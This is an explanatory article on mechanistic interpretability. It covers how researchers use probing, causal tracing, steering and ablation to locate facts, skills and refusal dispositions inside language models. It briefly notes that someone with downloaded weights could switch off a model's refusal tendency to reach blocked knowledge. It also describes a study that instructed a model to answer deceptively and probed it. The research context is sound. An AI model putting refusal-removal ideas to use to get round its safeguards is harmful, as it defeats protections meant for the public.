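# Where language models store facts, skills and dispositions

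## What does it mean to say that a network stores something in a particular place?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a piece of text. Training adjusts billions of numbers in the network until its predictions fit a very large body of writing. The trained model can name the capital of France, do a sum that appears in no book, and refuse a request for bomb-making instructions. Nobody enters the facts one by one, and the model's parts aren't labeled by subject or function. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what each part does and which parts are responsible for behaviors like these.

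Researchers have a practical reason to look for where a model stores knowledge. A developer who knew where a model stored its knowledge of dangerous pathogens might be able to delete that knowledge without changing anything else. Whether this could work depends a good deal on what "stored" means.

### One prompt through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of similar layers. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) describes an early attempt to find where a model stores a fact. It used the prompt "The Space Needle is located in the city of", which GPT models reliably complete with the correct answer, "Seattle".

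The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and swaps each token for a vector, a long list of numbers. The list may have hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one, according to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Every position in the prompt now has its own vector, which travels up through the layers (GPT-3 has 96). No layer throws the vector away and starts again. Each one reads it, computes something, and adds the result:

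new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

This running total is called the residual stream. Because it is a sum, whatever an early layer adds stays available to every later layer unless a layer in between subtracts it.

The attention output comes from a set of attention heads, which copy information from some token positions to others. A head's query and key weights determine which positions it draws on, and its value and output weights determine what it copies from them. The MLP layer transforms each token's vector separately, using thousands of neurons. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a neuron as a pair of weight vectors. The first sets which pattern in the stream activates the neuron, and the second is what the neuron then adds to the stream.

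Back to Seattle. The model predicts the next word from the vector at the last token, "of", and that vector starts out containing nothing about towers or cities. So attention heads have to bring something over from "Space Needle". Somewhere along the way the network also has to supply "Seattle", a word that appears nowhere in the prompt. (The leading suspects are the MLP layers, acting as a kind of lookup table.)

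A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and they are the same for every prompt. Activations are the vectors that the model computes for one particular prompt and then discards. Strictly speaking, only the weights can store anything, since they are all that remains when the model is idle. But weights are hard to interpret directly, so researchers mostly examine or alter activations and then infer something about the weights, and many disputes about location start with that inference.

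### Facts, skills and dispositions

Meng and colleagues write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Space Needle, city, Seattle). A model has the fact if it can supply the object when given the subject and relation.

A skill is a procedure that the model can apply to inputs it has not seen before. One example is breadth-first search, which explores a network of linked points by visiting the nearest ones first. In *Stability Does Not Mirror Plasticity*, Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took the contrast between facts and skills from research on human memory, where patients with amnesia learned to read mirror writing without remembering that they had practised. To measure memory, they trained a model on sequences of random tokens, which have no pattern, so the model can reproduce them only by memorizing them. To measure skill, they asked for breadth-first searches of networks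 absent from the training data, so memorized answers would not help.

A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way across many topics. The standard example is refusing harmful requests, whether they concern poison or malware. Developers train dispositions into models mostly during post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

Dispositions are harder to measure than facts or skills. Many studies have given models personality or values questionnaires, but *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) points out that consistent answers can come from response bias, a reaction to the format of the answer options rather than the content of the question. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) notes that a model's self-reported dispositions may not match its behavior. Refusal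 avoids some of these problems because researchers can send a model a thousand harmful requests and count how many it refuses.

Most real behaviour draws on facts, skills and dispositions at once. Suppose a restaurant runs a chatbot with instructions to keep its recipes private, and a customer asks for the quantities needed to make a sauce for forty guests. The list of ingredients is a matter of fact, scaling it up from four portions takes skill, and whether the chatbot answers at all depends on a disposition. The customer learns very little from a refusal about whether the chatbot knows the recipe or could scale it. Someone testing a model for safety has the same problem when the model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent.

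The terms "fact", "skill" and "disposition" describe aspects of a model's behaviour, and a single answer can involve all three. Whether the network's parts divide in the same way is an empirical question. Training rewards good predictions, and it does not require the network to store facts in one set of weights and dispositions in another.

### Three senses of localization

Suppose a researcher announces that the location of the Space Needle is "in layer 20". There are at least three things this could mean.

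Saying that a network stores something in a particular place could mean that the information can be read there, which is called representational localization. For example, a researcher might train a probe, a simple classifier, on the vectors that leave layer 20 and find that it correctly separates landmarks in Seattle from landmarks elsewhere.

Causal localization is the claim that changing the activity at layer 20 changes the answer. The researcher replaces the vector at "Needle" with the matching vector from a prompt about the Colosseum, and the model now answers "Rome".

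If a fact is localized at layer 20 in the editable sense, changing the weights there changes the fact the model has stored. To use Meng and colleagues' example, the edited model places the Space Needle in Paris however the question is worded, and still places other landmarks correctly.

In practice, one of these can be true without another, so they are not three grades of evidence for the same underlying truth. For example, the features that best match a probe's reading of a network may not be the ones that most affect its answer. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a nine-billion-parameter model from Google, to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They took an existing probe for truth and broke the vectors at layer 20 into components called features, drawn from a learned set of 16,384. Then they ranked the features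 twice, by how closely each lined up with the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to it. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both lists.

That is about twenty times what chance would give, so the probe had some relevance. But when they switched off features that ranked high on both lists, the model's answer flipped on 13 to 27 percent of statements, depending on how many features they removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6 percent, and removing random ones flipped 1 percent. The gap was smaller when they repeated the experiment on five resamplings of the data (10.5 against 5.9 percent), although the order never changed. This is one model, one layer and one task, but it shows that a good probe can rely heavily on information that the model barely uses.

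The mismatch also occurs in the other direction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers, which process images, on a counting task. In the middle layers, vectors at the positions of the objects influenced the final count even though a probe could hardly read the count from them. In the last layers, a probe could easily read the count from the vectors at those positions, but they no longer influenced the output.

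Getting from causal to editable is hard because causal tests on activations don't show which weights to edit. The vector at layer 20 is the sum of everything the layers up to that point have added. If swapping it changes the answer, the decisive information passed through that point, but any of those layers could have put it there. A successful edit also doesn't prove that the content was originally stored in the edited weights. A strong enough push towards "Paris", added anywhere before the output, might override a "Seattle" that is still intact elsewhere.

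There is very little direct evidence on whether the places where a probe can read a fact are also good places to edit it. Researchers have rarely measured all three properties on the same facts in the same model.

### More features than neurons

A claim about location must also specify a unit. Layers, heads and neurons are parts that engineers designed, and in language models a single neuron seems rarely to stand for one recognizable thing. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them less convenient as units.

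In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave what is still the standard explanation. They describe a feature as a property of the input, such as "this text mentions a tower", that the network represents as a direction, meaning a particular pattern of values across many neurons. They trained tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When all the features were usually present, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it represented all five, with directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

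The five directions interfere with each other, so when one feature is active, its neighbours also appear faintly active. But if features are rarely active together, the network can tolerate this noise. This arrangement is called superposition. It becomes far more powerful in larger spaces, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Elhage and colleagues said it was unclear how much of this would carry over to real networks. Real networks are certainly under pressure to economize on neurons, though. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) estimates that large models have at least hundreds of millions of features, and quite likely orders of magnitude more, so giving each feature its own neuron would be infeasible without a much bigger model.

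The same content can be both compact and spread out. A fact may lie along a single direction and still involve thousands of neurons, each of which also helps represent other things. Deleting those neurons to remove the fact will damage the other things too. If a search finds no single neuron for the fact, this shows only that the fact's location is not a neuron, and the location may still be compact.

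### Storage, access and expression

So far, "the model has the fact" has meant that the weights contain the information, the computation on a given prompt retrieves it, and it appears in the output. If any of these steps fails, the model may give a wrong answer or no answer.

Peng and colleagues separated storage from access in a small transformer of 25 million parameters. After the model had memorized random sequences, they reset one kind of component to its untrained state, retrained the whole model on a tenth of the sequences, and tested it on the other nine tenths. Random sequences can't be guessed, so anything the model recovered must have survived in the parts they had not reset. When the model had plenty of spare capacity, it recovered essentially nothing after they reset the MLP layers, but 42 percent after they reset the query and key weights of the attention heads and 35 percent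 after they reset the value and output weights. With more to memorize, recovery after an attention reset fell below 5 percent, and at the heaviest loads the attention weights seemed to hold some of the content themselves. So MLP layers mainly store content and attention mainly provides access to it, but the division is not strict.

The same paper gives a reason not to judge deletion by what a model can no longer produce. After training only the value and output weights on a new skill, the model could reproduce 19 percent of what it had memorized, compared with 28 percent after training the MLP layers. Mixing 1 percent of the old sequences into the training raised these figures to 76 and 56 percent, respectively. Apparently, most of the memories that had seemed lost from the first model were still there, but the training had kept the model from retrieving them.

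Something similar happens in full-sized models. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024) described a model that gave "Seattle" as the capital of Washington state while assigning a high probability to the correct answer, Olympia. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between the facts a model encodes and the facts it knows, using 13 models and 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They count a fact as encoded if the model can supply it when given the text that precedes it in the original passage. They count it as known only if the model also answers four questions about it, two in each direction (for example, where Oasis played their first gig, and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club).

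By these measures, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encode 95 to 98 percent of the facts but fail to recall 25 to 33 percent when they answer without reasoning first. Part of that gap comes from the definitions, since one success counts as encoding and one failure rules out knowing. But the definitions can't explain all of it. Models that did worse on the reversed questions had no such disadvantage when choosing the right answer from a list, and letting them reason before answering recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly.

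A model may hold information and be able to retrieve it, but refuse at the last step, when it would state the answer. From outside, this can look much like ignorance, but the two call for different precautions. Talking a model out of refusing gains a user nothing if the knowledge is gone. But if only the refusal prevents an answer, anyone who can download the weights and switch off the tendency to refuse can get all the information it blocked.

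A developer therefore has two jobs. One is to remove what a model knows about building a pathogen, and the other is to strengthen or remove its habit of refusing dangerous requests. It is not obvious that a developer can change either the knowledge or the habit without affecting the other.

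## How do probing, causal tracing and steering locate something, and what can each show?

To find out whether a model stores its knowledge separately from its habits, researchers first have to locate both. Probing reads the model's activation vectors without changing them. Causal tracing copies vectors from one run of the model into another. Steering shifts the vectors in a chosen direction, and ablation removes a direction or a whole component. All four methods work on activations, so none can establish editable localization, which is a claim about weights.

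### Probing

Suppose a researcher wants to know by which layer a model has worked out that a landmark is in Seattle. She runs a few hundred sentences about landmarks through the model and saves the vector at the last token of each landmark's name, after every layer. Then she trains a separate classifier for each layer on most of the sentences and tests it on the rest. The standard choice is a linear classifier:

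probabilities = softmax(Ah + b)

Here h is the saved vector, A and b are numbers that training adjusts, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. With only two possible answers, the probe needs just a single direction w. It multiplies each entry of h by the matching entry of w, adds up the results (written w · h), and predicts "Seattle" if the total is high. If the probes do no better than chance up to layer 5 but reach 95 percent accuracy from layer 12 on, the information becomes readable between those layers.

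That would be evidence for representational localization, provided the probe got the answer from the model's vectors. But if the same landmarks appear in the probe's training and test sentences, the probe could have memorized which ones are in Seattle.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They trained probes to identify each word's part of speech from the vectors of ELMo, an early language model that was not a transformer. Then they set the probes a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary had a random tag that never changed, so "dog" might count as an adverb wherever it appeared. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so the probe had to memorize them. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

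selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on real parts of speech and 71.2 percent on random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0. A small neural network used as a probe did about as well on the real ones, at 97.3 percent, but scored 92.8 percent on the random ones, a selectivity of only 4.5. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats low selectivity as inconclusive, because the probe may or may not have relied on the relevant structure.

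Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can change which one looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that only the probe can be responsible for success on random tags. If a model's vectors make it very easy to tell which word is which, a high control score partly reflects the vectors. Researchers still use control tasks, and the better versions match the control to a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which vectors from a model's written-out reasoning would produce the right answer when patched in. Vectors from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could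 do well by detecting position. The control probes were therefore trained on labels shuffled among vectors at the same position. The real probes still beat them by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Even a very selective probe can't show that the model uses what it reads.

### Lenses and sparse autoencoders

Researchers can also read a vector with the model's own output step. This is the logit lens:

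logits = W · LayerNorm(h)

LayerNorm rescales the vector, and W is the matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, or logit. The result is roughly what the model would predict if it skipped its remaining layers. Vectors from middle layers don't quite match the format the output step uses, so the tuned lens first applies a small correction learned for each layer.

Results depend heavily on the choice of reader. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tested Gemma-2-2B on completions such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,". The logit lens got none of them right before layer 18, while a small trained network reading the same vectors was 91 percent accurate at layer 5. The tuned lens produced its first correct readings two to five layers earlier than the logit lens, but this did not close the gap. Memorization is again a concern with a flexible trained reader,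 so the truth may lie somewhere between the logit lens and trained network results.

A sparse autoencoder helps with superposition, where a network represents more features than it has neurons. It is a separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each vector as a sum of a few of them:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is a learned direction, each f measures how strongly that direction is active, b is a constant, and training keeps nearly all the f's at zero. The deception experiment by Tiwari and colleagues used features of this kind. Researchers can probe, ablate or steer with single features. But the reconstruction is approximate, and a dictionary of a different size may divide the same vector differently, so a feature is still a hypothesis about what the model represents.

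### Causal tracing and the Space Needle

Activation patching tests causal localization. It takes three runs of the model, which Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe as follows:

1. In the clean run, the model processes a normal prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves its internal vectors.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes a damaged or altered prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in".
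3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one internal vector with its saved clean version.

If the model now answers "Paris", the restored vector carried enough information to bring the answer back. The researcher repeats the third run for every layer and token position to map where restoration works.

Causal tracing is the version that Meng and colleagues used for facts. They corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens before the first layer, then restored one state at a time. They defined two quantities in terms of the probability of the correct answer:

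total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(corrupted, one state restored) − P(corrupted)

The total effect is how much damage the noise did, and the indirect effect is how much of it a single restored state repairs.

In the Space Needle example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), the model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 on the clean prompt and 0.001 after the noise, so the total effect was 0.922. Suppose that restoring one window of MLP layers at "le", the last token of "Needle", raised the probability to 0.400, a figure invented for illustration. The indirect effect would be 0.400 − 0.001 = 0.399, or about 43 percent of the total effect.

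Restoring this window of layers by itself recovers 43 percent of the lost probability. That doesn't mean 43 percent of the fact is in those layers, because the percentages for different places overlap and can easily add up to more than 100. They overlap because a vector high in the network already contains much of what lower layers added.

The Space Needle is also an unusually clear example. Meng and colleagues tested 1,000 statements on GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and found an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. The best single state restored 8.7 of those points. Tracing pointed mainly to MLP layers in the middle of the network, but Hase and colleagues found that it was a poor guide to which layer to edit.

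### How noise and window size shape the result

Meng and colleagues set the noise at three times the standard deviation of the token vectors. Zhang and Nanda repeated the test on GPT-2 XL and compared adding noise with swapping the subject for a similar one. Adding noise gave a clear peak around layer 16, but swapping the subject gave a much less obvious peak, two to five times lower across window sizes.

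Part of the reason may be that noise disrupts more than the model's recall of the fact. Zhang and Nanda examined GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". On normal sentences, the attention heads that copy the name put 58 percent of their attention on "Mary". After noise was added, they put 26 percent on "Mary" and 21 percent on "John". When a name was swapped instead, the heads worked as usual, with the two names' roles reversed. Noise can therefore push the model into a state that never occurs with ordinary text, and Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping where possible.

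Swapping, however, can only locate information that differs between the two subjects. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are both famous landmarks in European capitals, so exchanging them leaves that shared information in place. Noise also doesn't always exaggerate the peak. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, swapping gave a sharper peak than noise did.

Researchers often restore several neighbouring layers at once, and the size of this window affects the result. The Space Needle figures come from a trace with windows of ten layers. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda compared restoring a whole window with restoring each of its layers separately and adding up the effects. For windows of three, five and ten layers, restoring the whole window gave a peak 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum. The layers may do something together that none of them can do alone,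 or the restored window may block corrupted information from re-entering. A peak at "layer 15" in a plot of such results describes a group of layers centred on layer 15.

The choice of score can also hide components that lower the probability of the right answer. Restoring one of them should lower that probability further, but the noised model already gives "Seattle" only 0.001, so the probability can fall by at most 0.001, which is too little to notice on a graph. Zhang and Nanda recommend using the difference between the logits of the right answer and a wrong one, since this can keep falling.

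### Steering and ablation

Steering usually starts from a difference of means. The researcher collects two sets of prompts, say positive and negative reviews, averages the model's vectors over each set at some layer, and subtracts:

d = average(positive) − average(negative)

To steer, she adds a multiple of this vector to the residual stream while the model runs. To ablate the direction, she first rescales d to length one, which gives u, and then subtracts whatever part of the vector lies along it:

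steering: h′ = h + αd

ablation: h′ = h − (h · u)u

In an invented example with two-entry vectors, the positive average is (5, 2) and the negative average is (1, 2), so d is (4, 0) and u is (1, 0). A review with the vector (2, 7) becomes (4, 7) when steered with α = ½, and (0, 7) when ablated. A neutral first entry would be 3, midway between the averages. Ablation sets it to 0, which is below even the negative average of 1, so the review now looks more negative than a typical negative one. Some researchers therefore replace the component with its average value, or with its value from another prompt.

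Steering and ablation both test causal localization. If steering along a direction at a given layer changes the tone of the model's reply, that intervention is sufficient to change the tone. Ablation is supposed to show whether the model needs the direction.

It would be convenient if a good probe direction were also the best steering direction, but a probe has a different job. To separate the classes cleanly, it should lean away from directions in which positive reviews already differ a lot among themselves. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, built a range of directions between the two:

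w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹d, rescaled to length one

Σ describes how vectors vary within each class, I is the identity matrix, and a larger λ makes that variation count less. When λ is very large, w points along the difference of means, and as λ shrinks, w moves towards the direction suited to probing. The directions were compared at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for probing was. The same was true in 59 of 60 cases in a sweep over layers for truthfulness and sentiment.

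### Why the best layer for steering may not be the source

Suppose layer 12 detects that a request is harmful, and layer 20 reads this information and starts a refusal. The residual stream carries the information through every layer in between, so adding a steering vector at layer 15 or 18 could trigger a refusal just as well, even though neither layer contributes to the detection or the refusal. The best layer for steering depends on whether enough layers remain to respond to the added vector, and on whether they read it in that form.

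Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, compared reading and steering emotion in three models that handle text, audio and images. The best layer for reading and the best layer for steering were 7, 10 and 9 layers apart in the three models. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, probes did best at the last of 28 layers, where steering towards joy worked no better than a random push. By that layer, the next word is practically determined. The paper reports a 26-fold advantage for steering in the middle, but this compares steering four middle layers with steering only the last one. When a single layer was steered in each case, the advantage was about sevenfold, and the middle layer's effect was too noisy to rule out zero. In MiniCPM-o-4.5, another of the models, steering four layers towards joy had no clear effect, so the "best" steering layer for that model doesn't mean much.

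A rule such as "steer in the middle" doesn't hold generally. Billa found that steering Gemma-2-2B towards a particular next word worked only in late layers, once the answer could be read with the logit lens. Across layers, lens accuracy and steering success had a correlation of 0.78, which fell to 0.51 after controlling for depth, since both rise in later layers. Probe accuracy helps identify a good layer to steer in some cases but not others. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) found that, in speech models, probe accuracy had almost no relation to steering benefit for speaker sex in Whisper but a clear one for age in HuBERT, where the best layer for probing was next to the best layer for steering.

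Steering can be weak evidence of location even when it works very well. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) revisited a set of attention heads that seemed to hold a model's truthfulness. Steering them with a simple rule had worked much better than steering random heads. But with properly optimized steering vectors, steering 16 random heads often worked just as well. The original difference apparently came from poor steering vectors and was weak evidence of where truthfulness is located.

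### What ablation leaves behind

Removing a direction doesn't necessarily remove the information. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a minimal example in which a vector contains the same yes-or-no answer twice, as (y, y), and a probe reads the first copy. Ablating the probe's direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read the answer from the second copy. The model's performance collapses if it used the first copy and doesn't change if it used the second. Neither result shows whether the model needs the information, because the vector still contains it.

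Jiang found this in practice, mostly in four-layer models that tracked simple properties of a sequence, such as whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. After Jiang removed one direction, newly trained probes were almost as accurate as the original ones. Jiang then kept removing directions, training a new probe each time, until no linear probe beat chance or 100 directions had been removed. On two of the tasks, removing one direction had reduced performance by at most 4.9 percent. Removing the whole set eliminated between 78 and 98 percent of above-chance performance in nine of ten combinations of task and model, while removing the same number of random directions eliminated under 4 percent.

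The one exception was a training run of a small Mamba model (an alternative to the transformer). After the removals, no linear probe could read the answer, but the model still solved the task well. The information may have survived in a form that linear probes can't read.

### Self-repair

Another problem with ablating a whole component is that other components may make up for the loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a seven-billion-parameter model at Google DeepMind, using 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced one layer's output at a time with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the logit of the model's original answer. After they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle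 of the network, where the effect was strongest, these changes restored about 70 percent of the lost logit, so a layer that had contributed 10 points would seem to contribute only 3.

The model did this even though it had trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and that had been one proposed explanation. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) later found the effect for individual attention heads in several models, on ordinary text as well as facts, although the repair was noisy and incomplete.

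*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) gives a simpler explanation of "repair" than a backup that switches on when something breaks. Suppose one neuron adds 10 points to the answer "True", which causes a later neuron to subtract 4. Switching off the first neuron removes both contributions, so the score falls by 6 instead of 10. The smaller drop looks like partial repair, but the later neuron has only stopped subtracting its 4 points.

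To test this, Ahmad and colleagues asked four models of seven to nine billion parameters whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the true-or-false answer. They gradually reduced the signal in these neurons to tell the two explanations apart, since a backup should not respond until the reduction reaches some threshold, while a counterweight should change in proportion. Of the 81 later units they tested, 68 changed roughly linearly, and 52 of those were counterweights. They had searched for units linked to words such as "true" and "false", so the proportions may not hold for whole models. Still, the result is consistent with McGrath and colleagues' observation that the counteracting effect of late MLP layers weakened.

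Under either explanation, a small drop after an ablation doesn't prove that a component is irrelevant. Researchers can check whether it matters by measuring how later components change, or by ablating several components together. The same effect may weaken steering. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering towards happiness at one layer faded within a few layers and left the model's behaviour unchanged, while steering at a range of layers changed the output.

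| Method | What it changes | What it can show | Commonest misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | Nothing in the model | A classifier can read the information at this layer | The model uses the information |
| Logit lens and tuned lens | Nothing in the model | Which next word the vector already favours | The model lacks the information until the word appears |
| Sparse autoencoder | Nothing, until a researcher ablates or steers a feature | A compact description of a vector, ready for testing | The features are the model's own basic parts |
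| Activation patching and causal tracing | Replaces an internal vector with one from another run | This state, or window of states, can bring the answer back | The layer with the largest effect stores the fact |
| Steering | Adds a vector to the residual stream | A push at this point is enough to change behaviour | The behaviour originates at the layer where steering works best |
| Ablation | Removes a direction or switches off a component | The output is sensitive to this particular removal | If nothing changes, the model didn't need it |

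## Which layers recall a fact about a person, place or thing?

In GPT-style models, most evidence suggests that MLP layers in the lower and middle part of the network recall the fact when they process the last token of the subject's name. Attention heads in higher layers then move the answer to the end of the prompt. Researchers developed this account between 2020 and 2023, mostly by studying models with up to six billion parameters. Later experiments found that some model families fit it less well.

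### MLP layers as lookup tables

MLP layers contain about two-thirds of a typical transformer's weights, but early research on transformers mostly examined attention. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that each MLP layer works like a table with thousands of rows. Each row is a neuron, whose two weight vectors serve as a key to match and a value to add. (These have nothing to do with the key and value weights of attention heads.) Leaving out constant terms, the layer computes

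MLP(x) = f(x · k₁)v₁ + f(x · k₂)v₂ + …

Here x is the incoming vector, each k is a key, each v is a value, and f turns negative scores into zero. Take an invented layer with three neurons and the input x = (2, 1):

| Neuron | Key | x · key | After f | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 3 | 3 | (0, 2) | (0, 6) |
| 2 | (1, −1) | 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | −2 | 0 | (5, 5) | (0, 0) |

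The layer adds its output, (1, 6), to the residual stream, changing it from (2, 1) to (3, 7). If the first neuron's value vector points towards "Seattle", the layer has pushed the stream strongly in that direction. The third neuron has the largest value vector but contributes nothing, because its key doesn't match.

The formula only restates what an MLP layer does, so whether the keys match anything recognizable has to be tested. Geva and colleagues did this in a 16-layer model with 247 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia text. They sampled 160 of the model's 65,536 neurons and gave graduate students the 25 pieces of training text that activated each one most. The students found at least one pattern for every sampled neuron. The texts often shared their last word, such as "substitutes", in the lower layers and were more likely to share a topic, such as television shows, in the upper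 layers.

The values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, up to 3.5 percent of neurons had a value vector whose top word matched the next word in the neuron's strongest example. That is far above chance (0.0004 percent) but still a small share of neurons. A typical input also activated between 10 and 50 percent of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, so if an MLP layer is a lookup table, it combines hundreds of entries at once. In at least 68 percent of cases, the layer's top prediction was not the top word for any of its neurons.

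*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still uses the formula, with the constant terms put back.

### Tracing a fact to the subject's last token

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to look for specific facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. At the last token of the subject, restoring MLP outputs raised the probability of the right answer by an average of up to 6.6 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt.

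It makes sense that the subject's last token matters so much, because each token in a GPT model can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. The last token of "Needle" is therefore the first position where the whole name is available.

A follow-up experiment gives better evidence that MLP layers recall facts than the peak alone. Meng and colleagues restored the clean vector at the subject's last token but kept the MLP outputs at that token corrupted. Restoring the vector at the lowest layers then had almost no effect, while restoring it at higher layers worked about as well as before. Freezing the attention outputs instead produced no such pattern. A clean vector at a low layer therefore seems to help mainly because of what the MLP layers above compute from it. Meng and colleagues proposed that middle MLP layers take in a subject and add its properties to the residual stream, and that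 attention then copies the result to the end of the prompt.

The early MLP site and the late attention site don't always have clearly separate roles. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) repeated the tracing in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* and found the two sites hard to tell apart for many facts, and also for prompts that tested grammar.

### From a name to an answer

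Causal tracing identifies states that can restore an answer, but it shows little about the steps in between. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) follows those steps in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using about 1,200 prompts for each model that it completed correctly.

They first blocked the last token of the prompt from attending to the subject, over a window of several layers at a time. In the middle and upper layers, this cut the probability of the answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking attention to the other words in the prompt, which express the relation, cut it by 35 to 45 percent, with the largest drop in lower layers. The last token therefore picks up the relation before it picks up the information about the subject.

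They then applied the logit lens to each subject's vector, took the 50 highest-scoring words, and counted how many appeared in Wikipedia passages about that subject, ignoring common words. The share rose through the layers to nearly half. At layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the words for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Avenger", "Tony" and "Stark". Switching off ten early MLP layers in a row lowered the share by about 88 percent, while switching off attention layers lowered it by less than 30 percent.

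The model seems to gather much more about Iron Man than any one question needs. This is hard to avoid when the relation comes after the subject, as in "The Space Needle is located in the city of", because the subject's tokens can't attend to later words. When the MLP layers process "Needle", their input doesn't indicate whether the prompt will ask about the tower's city, height or architect.

Attention usually picks out the attribute that the prompt asks for. In 68 percent of prompts given to GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer added a vector to the last token, and that vector's top word was the model's answer. MLP layers did this in 31 percent. The answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so the heads weren't just copying that vector's most prominent word.

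Before a model can look up a name, it has to put the name together. Many athletes are called Michael and many have the surname Jordan, so neither word is enough to identify a basketball player. Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact Finding*, examined this step in Pythia 2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion parameters. The team, at Google DeepMind, chose a narrow task, recalling which sport an athlete plays. Combining their results with Geva and colleagues' gives an account in three stages:

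1. Early layers combine the tokens of the name at its last token.
2. MLP layers add the subject's attributes to the vector there. Researchers call these the fact lookup layers.
3. Later attention heads extract the attribute that the prompt asks for and copy it to the last token.

Nanda and colleagues found good evidence for the second stage. They ran five of the model's MLP layers on their own, with the sum of the vectors for an athlete's name as input, and could read off the right sport for 86 percent of a filtered set of athletes. But they mostly failed to explain how the individual neurons did this. There may be little to explain, because knowing one athlete's sport hardly helps predict another's, so a network that has memorized them needn't contain any simpler rule. Names do sometimes offer clues to the sport, though, and many lookup tasks combine memorization with rules of thumb.

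The three-stage description also understates what attention does. Geva and colleagues examined cases where attention had extracted the answer, and found that some head's own weights linked the subject to that answer in 30 percent of them in GPT-2 XL and 39 percent in GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL, these links were spread over 150 heads, mostly in the upper half of the network. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) also found a more complicated process, in which several distinct mechanisms add to the score of the correct answer.

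### Knowledge neurons

If MLP layers look facts up, it is natural to ask which neurons hold a particular fact. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, had tried to find them in BERT-base, a 12-layer model that fills in blanks, as in "The capital of Ireland is ___". They gave each neuron a score:

score = w × (average over α from 0 to 1 of dP/dn, measured at n = αw)

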